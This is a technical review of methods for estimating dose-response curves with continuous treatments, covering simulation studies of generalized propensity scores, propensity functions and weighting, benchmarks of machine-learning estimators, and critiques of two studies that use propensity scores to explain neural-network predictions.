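With real data, nobody knows the true response curve, so an analyst can't tell how far an estimate is from it. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the curve, generates data from it and checks which estimators recover it. Zhao, van Dyk and Imai tested several score-based methods this way and urge caution about all of them. An estimator based on the propensity function, which van Dyk and Imai had developed earlier, did best in most of the tests.

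### A flat curve that the two-step method misses

The first simulation has 2,000 units and one covariate X, which is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The feature T is normal with mean X and variance 0.25. The outcome Y is normal with mean 10X and variance 1, regardless of T, so the true curve is flat at 5. Units with a high T tend to have a high X, which gives the unadjusted line a slope of about 5. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because any reasonable method should handle it, and a regression of Y on T and X recovers the flat curve.

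They gave the two-step method the correct score model. For the conditioning step they used a quadratic regression that Hirano and Imbens had suggested:

β(t, r) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃r + a₄r² + a₅tr

The estimated curve differed only slightly from the unadjusted line. A larger sample would not have helped. With unlimited data, the best-fitting quadratic leads to the curve

5 + (t − 0.5) × [0.48 + 6.03 exp(−(t − 0.5)²)]

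| t | True curve | Unadjusted line | Two-step curve with a quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

The adjustment removes none of the bias where T is between 0 and 1, which covers about half the units, and removes some of it outside that range.

### What the received score leaves out

The trouble lies in the shape of the true β, which we can derive exactly:

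1. The score is r(t, x) = 0.80 exp(−2(t − x)²). A unit's received score therefore reveals the distance d = |t − X| between its feature value and its covariate, but not which of the two is larger.
2. A unit with T = t and distance d has either X = t − d or X = t + d. Both values give the same density at t, so their relative frequency depends only on how common each is in the population.
3. Under the normal distribution of X, the lower value is exp(8d(t − 0.5)) times as common as the higher one. The mean of X is then t − d tanh(4d(t − 0.5)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.
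4. The mean outcome is ten times the mean of X:

β(t, r) = 10 [t − d tanh(4d(t − 0.5))]

In their *Supplementary appendix* (2019), Zhao and colleagues write the same function as a weighted average over the two possible values of X. For example, a unit with T = 1 and a received score of 0.11 has d = 1, so X is either 0 or 2. A value of 2 is three standard deviations above the mean, so X is almost certainly 0, and the expected outcome is only 0.4.

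| Received score | β at t = −0.5 | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (d = 0) | −5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.48 (d = 0.5) | −0.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.11 (d = 1) | 5.0 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

β is a straight line in t when the score is held at 0.80, but rises, falls and rises again when the score is held at 0.11. The quadratic regression can only fit a parabola in t at each score, with the same curvature at every score, so no coefficients can match the table.

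Hirano and Imbens's theorem still holds here. For any value t, all the units at distance d from it, whatever their own feature values, also have X = t − d or X = t + d in the proportions from step 3, so β is their mean potential outcome at t. Averaging β over all distances covers the whole population and gives the mean of 10X, which is 5 at every t. An analyst who knew the true β would therefore recover the flat curve exactly, so the error comes entirely from the fitted outcome model.

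The columns of the table are much simpler than the rows, because at a fixed t, β changes smoothly and in one direction with the score r, so a quadratic in r can fit it well. Zhao and van Dyk use this to fix the two-step method in *Causal Inference in Observational Studies with Non-Binary Treatments* (2013). They divide the units into about ten classes by feature value and fit a separate quadratic in r within each class. In a simulation with a curved response, the estimates had almost no bias except in the two outermost classes, where feature values vary most.

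Weighting also performed poorly in the first simulation. Zhao and colleagues tried a kernel smoother with naive weights, 1/r(t, X), and with stabilized weights. The stabilized version's intervals missed the true curve. The naive version was the only existing method whose intervals contained it, but its standard errors were very large.

This design is harder for weighting than it looks. The variance of a weighted estimate depends on E[1/r(t, X)], and here the density of X divided by the score is

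exp(2t² − 0.5 − 4x(t − 0.5))

The integral of this expression over all x is infinite at every t, so the usual variance formula fails, as in the earlier exponential example. A regression can still be accurate because the outcome is linear in X, so the regression extrapolates correctly to combinations of T and X that rarely occur.

### Why the propensity function behaves better

The propensity function summarizes the feature's conditional distribution by a parameter θ(X), such as its mean. Imai and van Dyk designed it to estimate an average effect, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to the full curve:

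μ(t) = E[ E[Y | T = t, θ(X)] ]

The procedure resembles the two-step method:

1. Fit a model of the feature and compute each unit's θ.
2. Fit a flexible smooth function of T and θ to the outcome.
3. For each value t, average the fitted function over all the units' values of θ, with T set to t.

Each unit has the same θ at every t, whereas its level-specific score changes with t. In the first simulation θ is X, so the function to estimate in step 2 is 10θ, a straight line that doesn't depend on t, rather than the wavy surface in the table. The estimator that uses θ came much closer to the true curve than any of the others. However, the comparison favors it, because with a single covariate, adjusting for the propensity function amounts to adjusting for the covariate itself.

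An older version of the method sorts units into classes by θ, fits a line within each class and averages the lines. In the first simulation, its bias shrank as the number of classes rose from 5 to 50. Also adjusting for θ within each class would have removed the bias, even with one class, because the outcome is linear in θ.

### A false wave

An obvious remedy is to replace the quadratic in the two-step method with a flexible smooth function of t and r. In the first simulation, this helped a little but also added a wave to the estimated curve. Zhao and van Dyk explain the wave with another example. Half the units have X close to 0 and a mean outcome of 0, and half have X close to 1 and a mean outcome of 4. The feature is normally distributed around X with variance 1 and has no effect on the outcome, so the true curve is flat at 2.

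| | Score of units with X near 0 | Score of units with X near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| t = 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

At t = 0, a high score indicates a unit with a mean outcome of 0, but at t = 1 it indicates one with a mean outcome of 4. The relationship between score and outcome therefore reverses within one unit of t, and at t = 0.5 the scores hardly separate the two groups. The received scores form two overlapping bell curves when plotted against T. The smooth function fitted to them has a cyclic pattern, which averaging carries into the response curve. An analyst could easily mistake this pattern for a real feature of the response.

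Zhao and van Dyk tested the estimators with more realistic covariates by adapting a well-known simulation by Kang and Schafer, in which four covariates affect both the feature and the outcome. Each unit of T raises the outcome by 1, but confounding gives the unadjusted line a slope of about −9.9. Over 1,000 datasets, the flexible two-step estimates were again wavy, and the naively weighted estimates varied widely. The propensity-function estimates had no noticeable bias and little variance.

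### Curved responses and uneven spread

The second simulation in the 2020 study has three correlated covariates and a feature that depends on the square of one of them. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of 2,000 units for each of four outcome models: linear, quadratic, lognormal and piecewise quadratic. All the methods again used the correct score model, but the outcome models they fitted were all wrong in some respect, as is usually the case in practice.

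The quadratic two-step method was biased in every case, even when its terms in t matched the true curve. Over a wide range of feature values, the true curve lay well outside the band that contained 95% of the method's estimates. Grouping units into classes by θ caused serious bias only when the analyst fitted straight lines to a curved response. The flexible propensity-function estimator removed nearly all the bias with a small increase in variance, and only stabilized weighting did about as well. Naive weighting estimates varied enormously when the true curve was linear. With 500 units instead of 2,000, all the estimates were less precise, but the methods ranked similarly.

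In the third simulation, the spread of the feature also depends on a covariate. With the correct score model and the standard rule for choosing the kernel's width, naive weighting failed numerically in 708 of the 1,000 datasets. Zhao and colleagues then searched for a better width, but the best one they found gave stable results in only 793 datasets. They point out that an analyst with a single dataset could hardly carry out such a search.

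A likely reason for the failures is that naive weights use the score at the chosen value t instead of at the unit's own value. If a unit's feature has a conditional standard deviation of 0.5 and its predicted and actual values are both 0, its density at t = 2 is only exp(−8) times the peak. Its inverse score there is therefore about 3,000 times as large as at its own value. Unless the kernel reduces the unit's influence by a larger factor, the unit dominates the estimate at t = 2, far from its own value. Stabilized weights avoid this problem because they use the score at the unit's own value.

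Zhao and colleagues also fitted a score model that wrongly assumed a constant spread. This made little difference to the flexible two-step method, and it changed the variance of the weighted estimates more than their bias. The propensity-function estimator did especially well with the wrong model. Under the correct model, θ has two components, a mean and a log-variance, so the outcome model has three inputs. Under the wrong model, it has only two. The simpler surface is easier to fit, and this advantage apparently outweighed the remaining confounding here. It would not if the neglected spread were an important source of confounding.

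### A test on real smokers

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues used data on 9,073 smokers from the 1987 National Medical Expenditure Survey. They kept the real covariates and smoking histories and simulated only the outcome, which represented the logarithm of medical spending. The feature is the logarithm of pack-years, where one pack-year means smoking a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year. A value of 3 is about 20 pack-years, for example a pack a day for 20 years.

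The simulated outcome depended on smoking and on age, which was the covariate most strongly correlated with pack-years. The simulations used three true curves: a quadratic, two joined line segments, and a "hockey stick" that is flat up to 3 and then rises. The score model included age, age at starting to smoke, sex, race, education, poverty status and seat-belt use.

The quadratic two-step method missed all three true curves and tended to follow the unadjusted one. The flexible version was somewhat more accurate, but its estimated curves were wavy. Naive weighting was biased, and stabilized weights gave practically the same results, although stabilized weights had done much better in the earlier simulations. The propensity-function estimate was close to the true curve up to a log pack-year value of about 3, then drifted back to the unadjusted curve.

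A plot of each smoker's actual log pack-years against θ, the value predicted from the covariates, showed the risk of this drift before any outcome model was fitted. To estimate the curve at t, the analyst needs outcomes near t for the full range of θ, but almost no one above 3 log pack-years has a low θ. One person just above 3 has a θ below 1, and Zhao and colleagues think that even this single point may limit the bias close to 3, but there are no similar points at higher values. The gap is partly structural, because pack-years take time to accumulate and a 20-year-old cannot have smoked a pack a day for two decades.

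The same kind of plot is less useful with the received score, because the scores at which the analyst must evaluate the outcome model change with t. With θ, one plot shows which parts of the curve rely on extrapolation. In the hockey-stick case, the whole rise does. An analyst who trusted the estimate only up to 3 would correctly report a flat curve there, but could say nothing reliable about heavier smoking.

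Like the first simulation, this test used one dataset for each true curve, while the second and third simulations used 1,000. Bootstrap bands show the sampling error, but an estimator's average bias is harder to distinguish from chance error with one dataset than with many.

### Choosing the outcome model by cross-validation

If the outcome model is the weak point, software could choose that model. Kreif, Grieve and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the Effect of a Continuous Treatment*, tried this on real data, where the true curve is unknown. They studied 488 British patients with traumatic brain injuries who had been transferred to a specialist centre within 24 hours. The feature was the transfer time, and the outcomes were cost and death within six months.

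When the outcome model was picked by hand, the shape of the curve depended on which model was used. Mortality generally rose with transfer time, but the quadratic model proposed by Hirano and Imbens implied that waiting 18 hours instead of 12 would save lives. Kreif and colleagues then used the Super Learner, an algorithm that fits several candidate models and finds the weighted combination with the lowest cross-validated error. It built the score model from normal and gamma distributions. For mortality, it gave all the weight to a simple outcome model without curved terms. Estimated mortality then rose steadily with transfer time, but the effect was not statistically significant.

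Cross-validation selected a simple model, but this is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. The squared error of the two-step outcome models ranged only from 0.1617 to 0.1644, and predicting the average death rate of 20.3% for everyone would give about 0.162. Transfer time and the score hardly predicted death, so cross-validation had little basis for choosing between shapes. It also measures prediction only at combinations of feature and score that occur in the data, while the averaging step also uses combinations that don't.

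The flexible score model also did not balance every covariate. Patients with mid-range transfer times were 3.9 years older than the rest before adjustment and 4.2 years older after it. An ordinary regression on all the covariates, also chosen by the Super Learner, led to the same conclusion with narrower intervals.

### Benchmarks for machine-learning estimators

Machine-learning researchers usually estimate a separate response curve for each kind of unit, E[Y(t) | X = x], which is a harder target than μ(t). In *Sources of Gain*, Bockel-Rickermann, Vanderschueren and colleagues (2024) asked what makes the standard tests of such estimators difficult. In nearly 1,500 experiments, they ran eight estimators on four popular benchmarks, changing one aspect of the data at a time.

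The table gives the average squared error on a benchmark that combines real data from cancer patients with simulated treatments, doses and responses. In the middle column, some doses are rarer than others, but the dose is unrelated to the covariates. The last column has the same overall distribution of doses, but the dose depends on the covariates, so there is confounding.

| Estimator | Evenly spread doses | Uneven doses | Uneven and confounded doses |
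|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.89 | 5.41 | 5.41 |
| Standard neural network | 3.20 | 5.33 | 5.30 |
| Boosted trees | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| VCNet, a network built for dose-response curves | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Single regression tree | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Uneven doses raised the errors, but confounding barely increased them. A single regression tree did best on the full benchmark, ahead of the networks designed for the task. Confounding made no difference on the other three benchmarks, although researchers had used such datasets to show that their methods handle confounding.

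Analysts still need to account for confounding. All eight estimators receive the covariates as inputs, so even the simplest adjusts for measured confounders, as the regression on T and X does in Zhao and colleagues' first simulation. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues also built a fifth dataset in which a higher dose helps some kinds of unit and harms others. Confounding substantially increased every estimator's error on this dataset, because an estimator has to learn several different curves and confounding leaves it few examples of each kind of unit at some doses.

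*Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (Stith, Barath and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCPFN, a neural network trained on a large number of simulated datasets in which unconfoundedness and overlap hold. It predicts response curves for a new dataset without further training. In a comparison of nine methods on six test datasets, CCPFN had the best average rank, 2.8, while Hirano and Imbens's generalized propensity score had 6.8. Three general-purpose models for tables, not designed for causal questions, had average ranks between 3.3 and 4.3.

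These ranks are weak evidence of how well the methods estimate average response curves, because the test measures error against each unit's own curve. In one dataset, the outcome is the distance between a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin and that patient's ideal dose, so each patient has a V-shaped curve that is lowest at their ideal dose. For two patients with ideal doses of 3 and 7, the average curve is flat between those doses and matches neither patient's curve. Even a perfect estimate of the average curve μ(t) would therefore score badly. The propensity score's error on this dataset was 418, compared with 40 for CCPFN.

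The ranking also depends on the task. When Stith and colleagues scored the methods on choosing the best dose for each unit, CCPFN's average rank worsened to 6.0, close to the propensity score's 6.3. An earlier neural network came first with an average rank of 2.2. They say there is a serious lack of broad benchmarks for continuous features.

Tests of the average curve still rely on a few small designs. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) uses two synthetic datasets, one of them from Hirano and Imbens's 2004 chapter, and a third dataset based on records of American twins. Sengupta and Imai designed a simulation in 2026 to compare their balancing weights with inverse-score weighting and a doubly robust estimator. The balancing weights were the most precise, with confidence intervals 4% to 10% shorter than those of the doubly robust estimator, and inverse-score weighting was the least precise.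 However, the simulation favours balancing weights because the mean outcome at each feature value is a weighted sum of the covariates, so balancing the covariates' averages is enough to remove the bias. A response with interactions between covariates would be a harder test.

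## Two studies that explain predictive models with propensity scores

Two studies have used propensity scores to explain predictive models, where the true response is usually unknown. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) estimates how strongly each input of a neural network affects the network's prediction, which serves as the outcome. *Task-Driven Causal Feature Distillation* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) estimates a response curve for every feature in a risk-prediction task and then trains a new network on the curves' values. The outcome in the second study is a recorded event, which may have causes that nobody recorded.

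### Six sets of weights and one slope per input

Khademi and Honavar take each input in turn as the feature T, treat the other inputs as covariates, and use the network's output as Y. They compute weights in six ways:

- Fong and colleagues' balancing score
- the nonparametric version of that score
- boosted trees
- an optimization that limits the remaining imbalance
- inverse-score weights from a generalized linear model, a standard regression
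- the Super Learner, which combines several score models

They then fit an outcome model to the weighted data. They count an input as a cause of the output if its estimated effect differs from zero at the 5% significance level.

Each estimate is a single slope, so it can miss a strong effect that changes direction. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), which inspired their work, fitted curves instead. In one example, a network classified iris flowers into three species. Small petals made it more likely to predict setosa, medium ones versicolor and large ones virginica. A straight line fitted to the versicolor curve could be almost flat, even though petal size strongly affects the network's predictions.

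The curves of Chattopadhyay and colleagues are partial dependence minus a baseline. The researchers approximate these curves from the network's derivatives, which requires access to its internal parameters. Khademi and Honavar wanted a method that needs only inputs and outputs. But they also assume that the user can run the model on any input, which makes a propensity score unnecessary for the reason given in the argument about query access.

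### Three features that move together

The first test uses 1,000 simulated samples with twelve features and two classes. Features 1 to 3 are each drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1 in class 1 and on −1 in class 0. The other nine features are noise centred on 0. Khademi and Honavar report that all six methods identify features 1 to 3 as the only causes of the network's output.

Their table doesn't quite support this. Feature 12 has an estimate of −0.19 with p = 0.04 in four of the six methods, so by their own rule those four should list it as a cause. A false positive would not be surprising, because with nine irrelevant features and independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

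Lack of overlap is a more serious problem. The two samples printed in the paper suggest a standard deviation of about 0.2 within each class. If features 2 and 3 are near 1, feature 1 is too, and a value of −1 would be ten standard deviations away. No sample of 1,000 will contain that combination. We can therefore estimate how the output changes when all three features switch together, but not what each one contributes, so the estimates across the six methods range from 0.62 to 2.53 for feature 1 and from 0.54 to 2.26 for feature 3.

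Chattopadhyay and colleagues had separated the three features by intervening on their own network. They replaced one feature at a time with random values centred on 0 and counted how many of a million predictions changed:

| Feature replaced | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,956 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 |

The network apparently did not use feature 3, although values near 0 are a milder test than a switch from 1 to −1. Khademi and Honavar find a significant effect of feature 3 with all six methods and describe their results as agreeing with this earlier study. They say they used its trained network, but they call it a three-layer network, and the original was a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. If it was the same network, all six methods were wrong about feature 3.

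The data were designed so that three features carry information about the true class, but a network can classify well using only one or two of them. The design doesn't show which features the network uses, so an explanation of the network has to be checked against the network itself.

### Handwritten digits

The second test uses a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Khademi and Honavar trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into ten numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. They estimated each number's effect on the predicted digit. For the digit 3, the methods picked out two of the ten, Z₂ and Z₇.

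To check this, they set one of these numbers to zero and reconstructed the image, which no longer looked like a 3. When they kept only Z₂ and Z₇ and set the rest to zero, the 3 was distorted but still recognizable. This shows that the two numbers affect how the autoencoder draws a 3. They didn't test whether the numbers also affect the classifier's response, which they could have done by running the classifier on the altered images. Ten numbers also can't hold all the information in 784 pixels, so the covariates may be missing some of what the classifier responds to.

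### One measurement in two columns

The third test uses a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from a person's age, gender and 16 measurements of their voice. The data come from UCI's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009), which contains 5,875 recordings of 42 people. Severity is measured on the UPDRS, a clinical scale from 0 to 176.

Several of the measurements describe jitter, the small variation in the length of successive vibrations of the voice. The estimated effect of one of them, Jitter:RAP, runs from about −4,800 to +23,800 points, depending on the weighting method. Another, Jitter:DDP, often has nearly the opposite estimate:

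| Weights | Jitter:RAP | Jitter:DDP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing score | −2,714 | 2,536 | −178 |
| Nonparametric version | 23,826 | 2,307 | 26,134 |
| Boosted trees | −3,561 | 3,591 | 30 |
| Optimization | 3,055 | −3,029 | 25 |
| Generalized linear model | −4,776 | 4,851 | 75 |
| Super Learner | −4,804 | 4,880 | 76 |

The definitions explain the pattern. For three successive vibrations of length a, b and c, RAP compares the middle one with the average of all three, while DDP compares the two successive changes in length:

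RAP: |b − (a + b + c)/3| = |2b − a − c| / 3

DDP: |(c − b) − (b − a)| = |2b − a − c|

Both measures average these amounts over a recording and divide by the average length, so DDP is always three times RAP. The manual of the speech-analysis program Praat gives the same relation in *PointProcess*. UCI's documentation describes both columns only as measures of variation in fundamental frequency, but the recorded values fit the relation. *Analyzing the effectiveness of vocal features in early telediagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Sakar, Serbes and Sakar, 2017) reports means of 0.0030 for RAP and 0.0090 for DDP in this dataset, and maxima of 0.0575 and 0.1726.

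Overlap therefore fails completely. When RAP is the feature, DDP is one of the covariates, so a recording with a DDP of 0.009 must have a RAP of 0.003, and the conditional density of RAP is zero at every other value. Weighting can't help, because every recording lies on the line DDP = 3 × RAP, and the two columns stay perfectly correlated under any positive weights, apart from rounding. Khademi and Honavar list overlap among their assumptions, but for continuous features they require only that the conditional density be "non-negative", as every density is.

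The near-opposite estimates suggest that the outcome regression included the other inputs and that the inputs were rescaled. The estimate for age is about 16 points, which can't be the effect of one year, because the participants' ages span 49 years and the whole scale has only 176 points. If each input runs from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, the estimate works out to about a third of a point per year, which is plausible. On that scale the RAP and DDP columns are identical except for rounding, so a regression that includes both can determine only the sum of their coefficients. If predictions rise by 75 points when both columns go from 0 to 1, coefficients of 75 and 0 fit the data, and so do −4,776 and 4,851, so the pair the software reports depends on rounding errors.

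The dataset contains a second such pair, Shimmer:APQ3 and Shimmer:DDA. They measure variation in loudness in the same two ways, and their maxima are 0.1627 and 0.488. All six methods give the two features estimates with opposite signs, and the estimates for APQ3 range from −1,095 to 5,119.

An analyst could avoid the problem by treating each pair as one feature. With access to the network, she could also set both columns to matching values and average the predictions. This would take little computation. Computing the average prediction at two values of each of the 18 inputs, over all 5,875 recordings, would take 211,500 runs of the network. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Oztireli and Gross (2019) trained the network and ran it 262,144 times to calculate exact Shapley values for a single recording.

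### How much agreement between methods is worth

Khademi and Honavar acknowledge that the methods sometimes disagree about the size and even the sign of an effect. They advise trusting the estimates on which the methods largely agree and questioning the rest. Disagreement is a useful warning, and it would lead a careful reader to reject the results for RAP. Checking only statistical significance would not, because four of the six estimates have p-values below 0.01, three of them negative and one positive.

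Agreement among the six methods is much weaker evidence, because they use the same data and covariates. The estimates in the last two rows of the table agree to within 1%, but they are meaningless. Four methods agree on feature 12 in the synthetic data because they all fit the same chance pattern, and all six agree on feature 3, which the network may not use.

All six methods estimate that higher absolute jitter significantly lowers the predicted severity, by 13 to 61 points, but this result is easy to misread. Paul Boersma's *Voice 2. Jitter* (2011), another page of the Praat manual, defines relative jitter as absolute jitter divided by the average length of a vibration. Relative jitter is one of the covariates, so if it stays the same while absolute jitter rises, the vibrations must be longer, which means the voice is lower. The estimate therefore compares lower voices with higher ones,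 and doesn't show that a less steady voice makes the network predict a milder disease.

The most credible result is for age, which no other column duplicates. All six methods give estimates between 15.2 and 16.8. Even for age, the p-values may be too small, because the 5,875 recordings come from only 42 people and Khademi and Honavar describe no correction for repeated recordings of the same person. Checking balance and overlap for each input, and running the network on altered inputs wherever possible, would be a better test than agreement among the methods.

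### Response curves as inputs to a risk model

Chu and colleagues estimate full curves, and they use the real outcome. They want to predict rare events such as insolvency from features that cause them. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit a neural network that predicts the event from all the features. A penalty pushes a feature's connections to the first hidden layer towards zero together, so unhelpful features drop out.
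2. Choose one feature as T and fit a second network that predicts T from the other features. This is the score model. It penalizes each covariate more heavily the less that covariate helped in step 1.
3. Estimate the curve μ(t) by Hirano and Imbens's conditioning and averaging.
4. Replace every recorded value of T with the height of the curve at that value. If 3% of companies would fail at a debt level of 2, a company with that debt level gets the number 0.03.
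5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every feature, then train a final network on the replaced values.

**Covariate selection** happens in step 2. The penalty on covariate k is proportional to

‖αₖ‖ / ‖βₖ‖^γ

where ‖αₖ‖ is the size of its connections in the score model, ‖βₖ‖ is the size of its connections in step 1, and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1, the penalty factor is 0.5 for a covariate whose connections in step 1 have size 2, and 100 for one with size 0.01. The score model therefore keeps confounders and covariates that affect only the outcome, and drops instruments, which would make the estimates less precise. A covariate that strongly affects the feature but only weakly affects the outcome may also drop out, even though it is a confounder.

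**The mixture density network** is the score model for continuous features. For each unit, it outputs the shares, centres and spreads of several simple distributions. The conditional density is the sum of these distributions, weighted by their shares. Suppose 70% of companies with certain covariates have a feature value near 10 and 30% near 20, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The density at 15 is then about 0.009. A single normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance would give 0.074, about eight times as much, and hide the gap between the groups.

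**The score vector** is the set of numbers in the last layer of the score network. In practice, Chu and colleagues use it instead of the single score because they think one number loses too much information. Their theorem on bias removal restates Hirano and Imbens's result for a single score and does not cover the vector. The vector could work like Imai and van Dyk's propensity function, but only if the score network is correct, and Chu and colleagues neither prove nor test this.

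To rank the features, they average each curve's height above its lowest point, giving every value in the feature's range equal weight. A stretch of the curve with hardly any data can therefore determine a feature's rank.

### Results on reading devices, simulated risks and companies

The only test of the causal estimates uses the News benchmark, which *Perfect Match* (Schwab, Linhardt and Karlen, 2018) extended to many treatments. It contains 5,000 newspaper articles, described by their word counts. The treatment is the device on which someone reads the article, such as a phone or a television, and the outcome is a simulated opinion of the article. The table shows the error in the estimated average effects, averaged over all pairs of devices.

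| Method | 2 devices | 4 devices | 8 devices | 16 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score matching | 4.89 | 30.19 | 22.09 | 18.81 |
| Propensity dropout | 4.69 | 8.47 | 7.29 | 10.65 |
| Perfect Match | 3.99 | 10.04 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| Chu and colleagues | 4.25 | 8.77 | 5.93 | 5.04 |

Propensity dropout and Perfect Match are neural networks that use the propensity score during training. Chu and colleagues' method does well overall, but for 4 devices propensity dropout has a lower mean error (8.47 against 8.77), although its results vary more. Chu and colleagues nevertheless state that their method is the best for 4, 8 and 16 devices. The benchmark doesn't test the mixture density network or any continuous curve, because devices are unordered categories.

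The remaining tests measure prediction by precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags. The simulated data have 20 features and 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are positive. The real data come from Alipay, a Chinese payments company, and describe 16,409 firms with 114 features. Of these firms, 1,867 are positive.

| Model | Simulated: precision | Simulated: recall | Alipay: precision | Alipay: recall |
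|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Standard neural network | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chu and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

If these rates held for all the Alipay firms, Chu and colleagues' model would correctly identify about 1,490 of the positive cases, with 240 false alarms. The transformer would correctly identify about 1,330, with 540 false alarms.

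This is a large improvement, but some of the competing models may have been poorly tuned. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.83 on the Alipay data, lower than the 0.89 that a rule calling every firm safe would have scored. Chu and colleagues also don't describe how they divided the firms into training and test sets. The curves are built from the outcomes, so if test firms contributed to the curves, some information about their outcomes leaked into the inputs.

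### Better prediction and correct curves

Even if the method predicted better in a fair comparison, that would not show that its curves are correct. A curve's height depends only on the feature value, so step 4 adds no information about an individual firm beyond what the training outcomes supply. The step may improve predictions only by making patterns easier to learn from a limited number of cases. Suppose the true risks at three levels of debt are 5%, 10% and 20%, and a confounded estimate gives 5%, 20% and 40%. The final network could predict equally well from either set, because both give each level a different number.

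Correct curves could even make predictions worse. If a feature doesn't affect the outcome, its true curve is flat, so every firm gets the same number and the feature no longer helps to tell firms apart. For example, news reports of unpaid bills might predict a firm's failure without contributing to it, and that information would be lost with a correct curve.

Chu and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would keep the final network and replace the adjusted curves with unadjusted ones. If the unadjusted curves predicted equally well, the propensity score would not be the reason for the improvement.

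Chu and colleagues compare two small simulations to explain why their model predicts better. In both, X₀ is the only cause of the event and is related to three other recorded features. In one, a hidden variable also affects those three features. Without the hidden variable, XGBoost has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.96, slightly better than their model's 0.90 and 0.95. With it, XGBoost's precision falls to 0.78 and its recall to 0.70, while their model's fall only to 0.82 and 0.89.

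Chu and colleagues conclude that the other models had relied on spurious correlations. But X₀ is an input in both simulations, and given X₀, the other three features add no information about the event. The best possible prediction rule therefore uses X₀ alone in both simulations, so the hidden variable by itself doesn't explain XGBoost's decline. The simulation also doesn't test hidden confounding of X₀, because the hidden variable doesn't affect the event.

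On the Alipay data, they find that 64 features differ significantly between positive and negative firms when the original values are used, and 52 after the replacement, including some that were not among the 64. They interpret this as removing spurious correlations and discovering new causal relationships. A curved association would have the same effect without any causal meaning. If firms with very low and very high values of a feature are both at risk, the average value may be the same in the two groups, but the average height of the curve will differ.

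### Employment and job apps

Chu and colleagues introduce their method with an example of a further difficulty. A model has to predict personal insolvency from employment status, use of job-hunting apps and gender. Unemployment raises the risk of insolvency and also makes people use the apps more, but the apps themselves don't affect the risk. An ordinary model might rely on app use and flag an employed person who is looking for a better job as at risk.

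The analysis of app use has to adjust for employment, but the analysis of employment has to leave out app use because app use is a consequence of employment. Chu and colleagues sort covariates into confounders, causes of the outcome only, instruments and unrelated variables, but have no category for consequences of the feature.

In their example this may do no harm, because app use says nothing more about insolvency once employment is known, and step 1 should remove it. A small change makes the problem real. Suppose the apps help unemployed people find work, with these invented numbers:

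| | Share who use the apps | Risk for app users | Risk for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed (10% of people) | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Employed (90% of people) | 20% | 2% | 2% |

If everyone were unemployed, 80% would use the apps and the risk would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12%. If everyone were employed, it would be 2%, so unemployment raises the risk by 10 percentage points. But app use now helps predict insolvency, so step 1 keeps it. Adjusting for it fixes the share of app users at the population's 26%. The estimated risk under unemployment becomes 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 20 = 17.4%, and the estimated effect is 15.4 points. The Alipay data probably contain many such consequences, since they combine financial statements, public opinion and corporate events. Falling sales, for example, can lead to bad publicity.

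*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this difficulty for a network's output by modelling how the inputs affect one another. It extends Chattopadhyay and colleagues' approach by dividing a feature's total effect into direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is the change in the output when the feature changes but its consequences stay at their baseline values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the feature stays at its baseline but its consequences take the values they would have had if the feature had changed.

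Suppose a network has learned the risks in the table, with employment as the baseline. The direct effect of unemployment is the change in risk when app use stays at 20%. The risk becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18%, which is 16 points above the baseline. The indirect effect is the change in risk when app use rises to 80% but people are still employed, and it is zero because the apps don't change their risk. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* describes the total effect as the sum of the two, but here the sum is 16 points and the total effect is 10. The difference of −6 points is the benefit unemployed people get from using the apps more, which neither definition counts.
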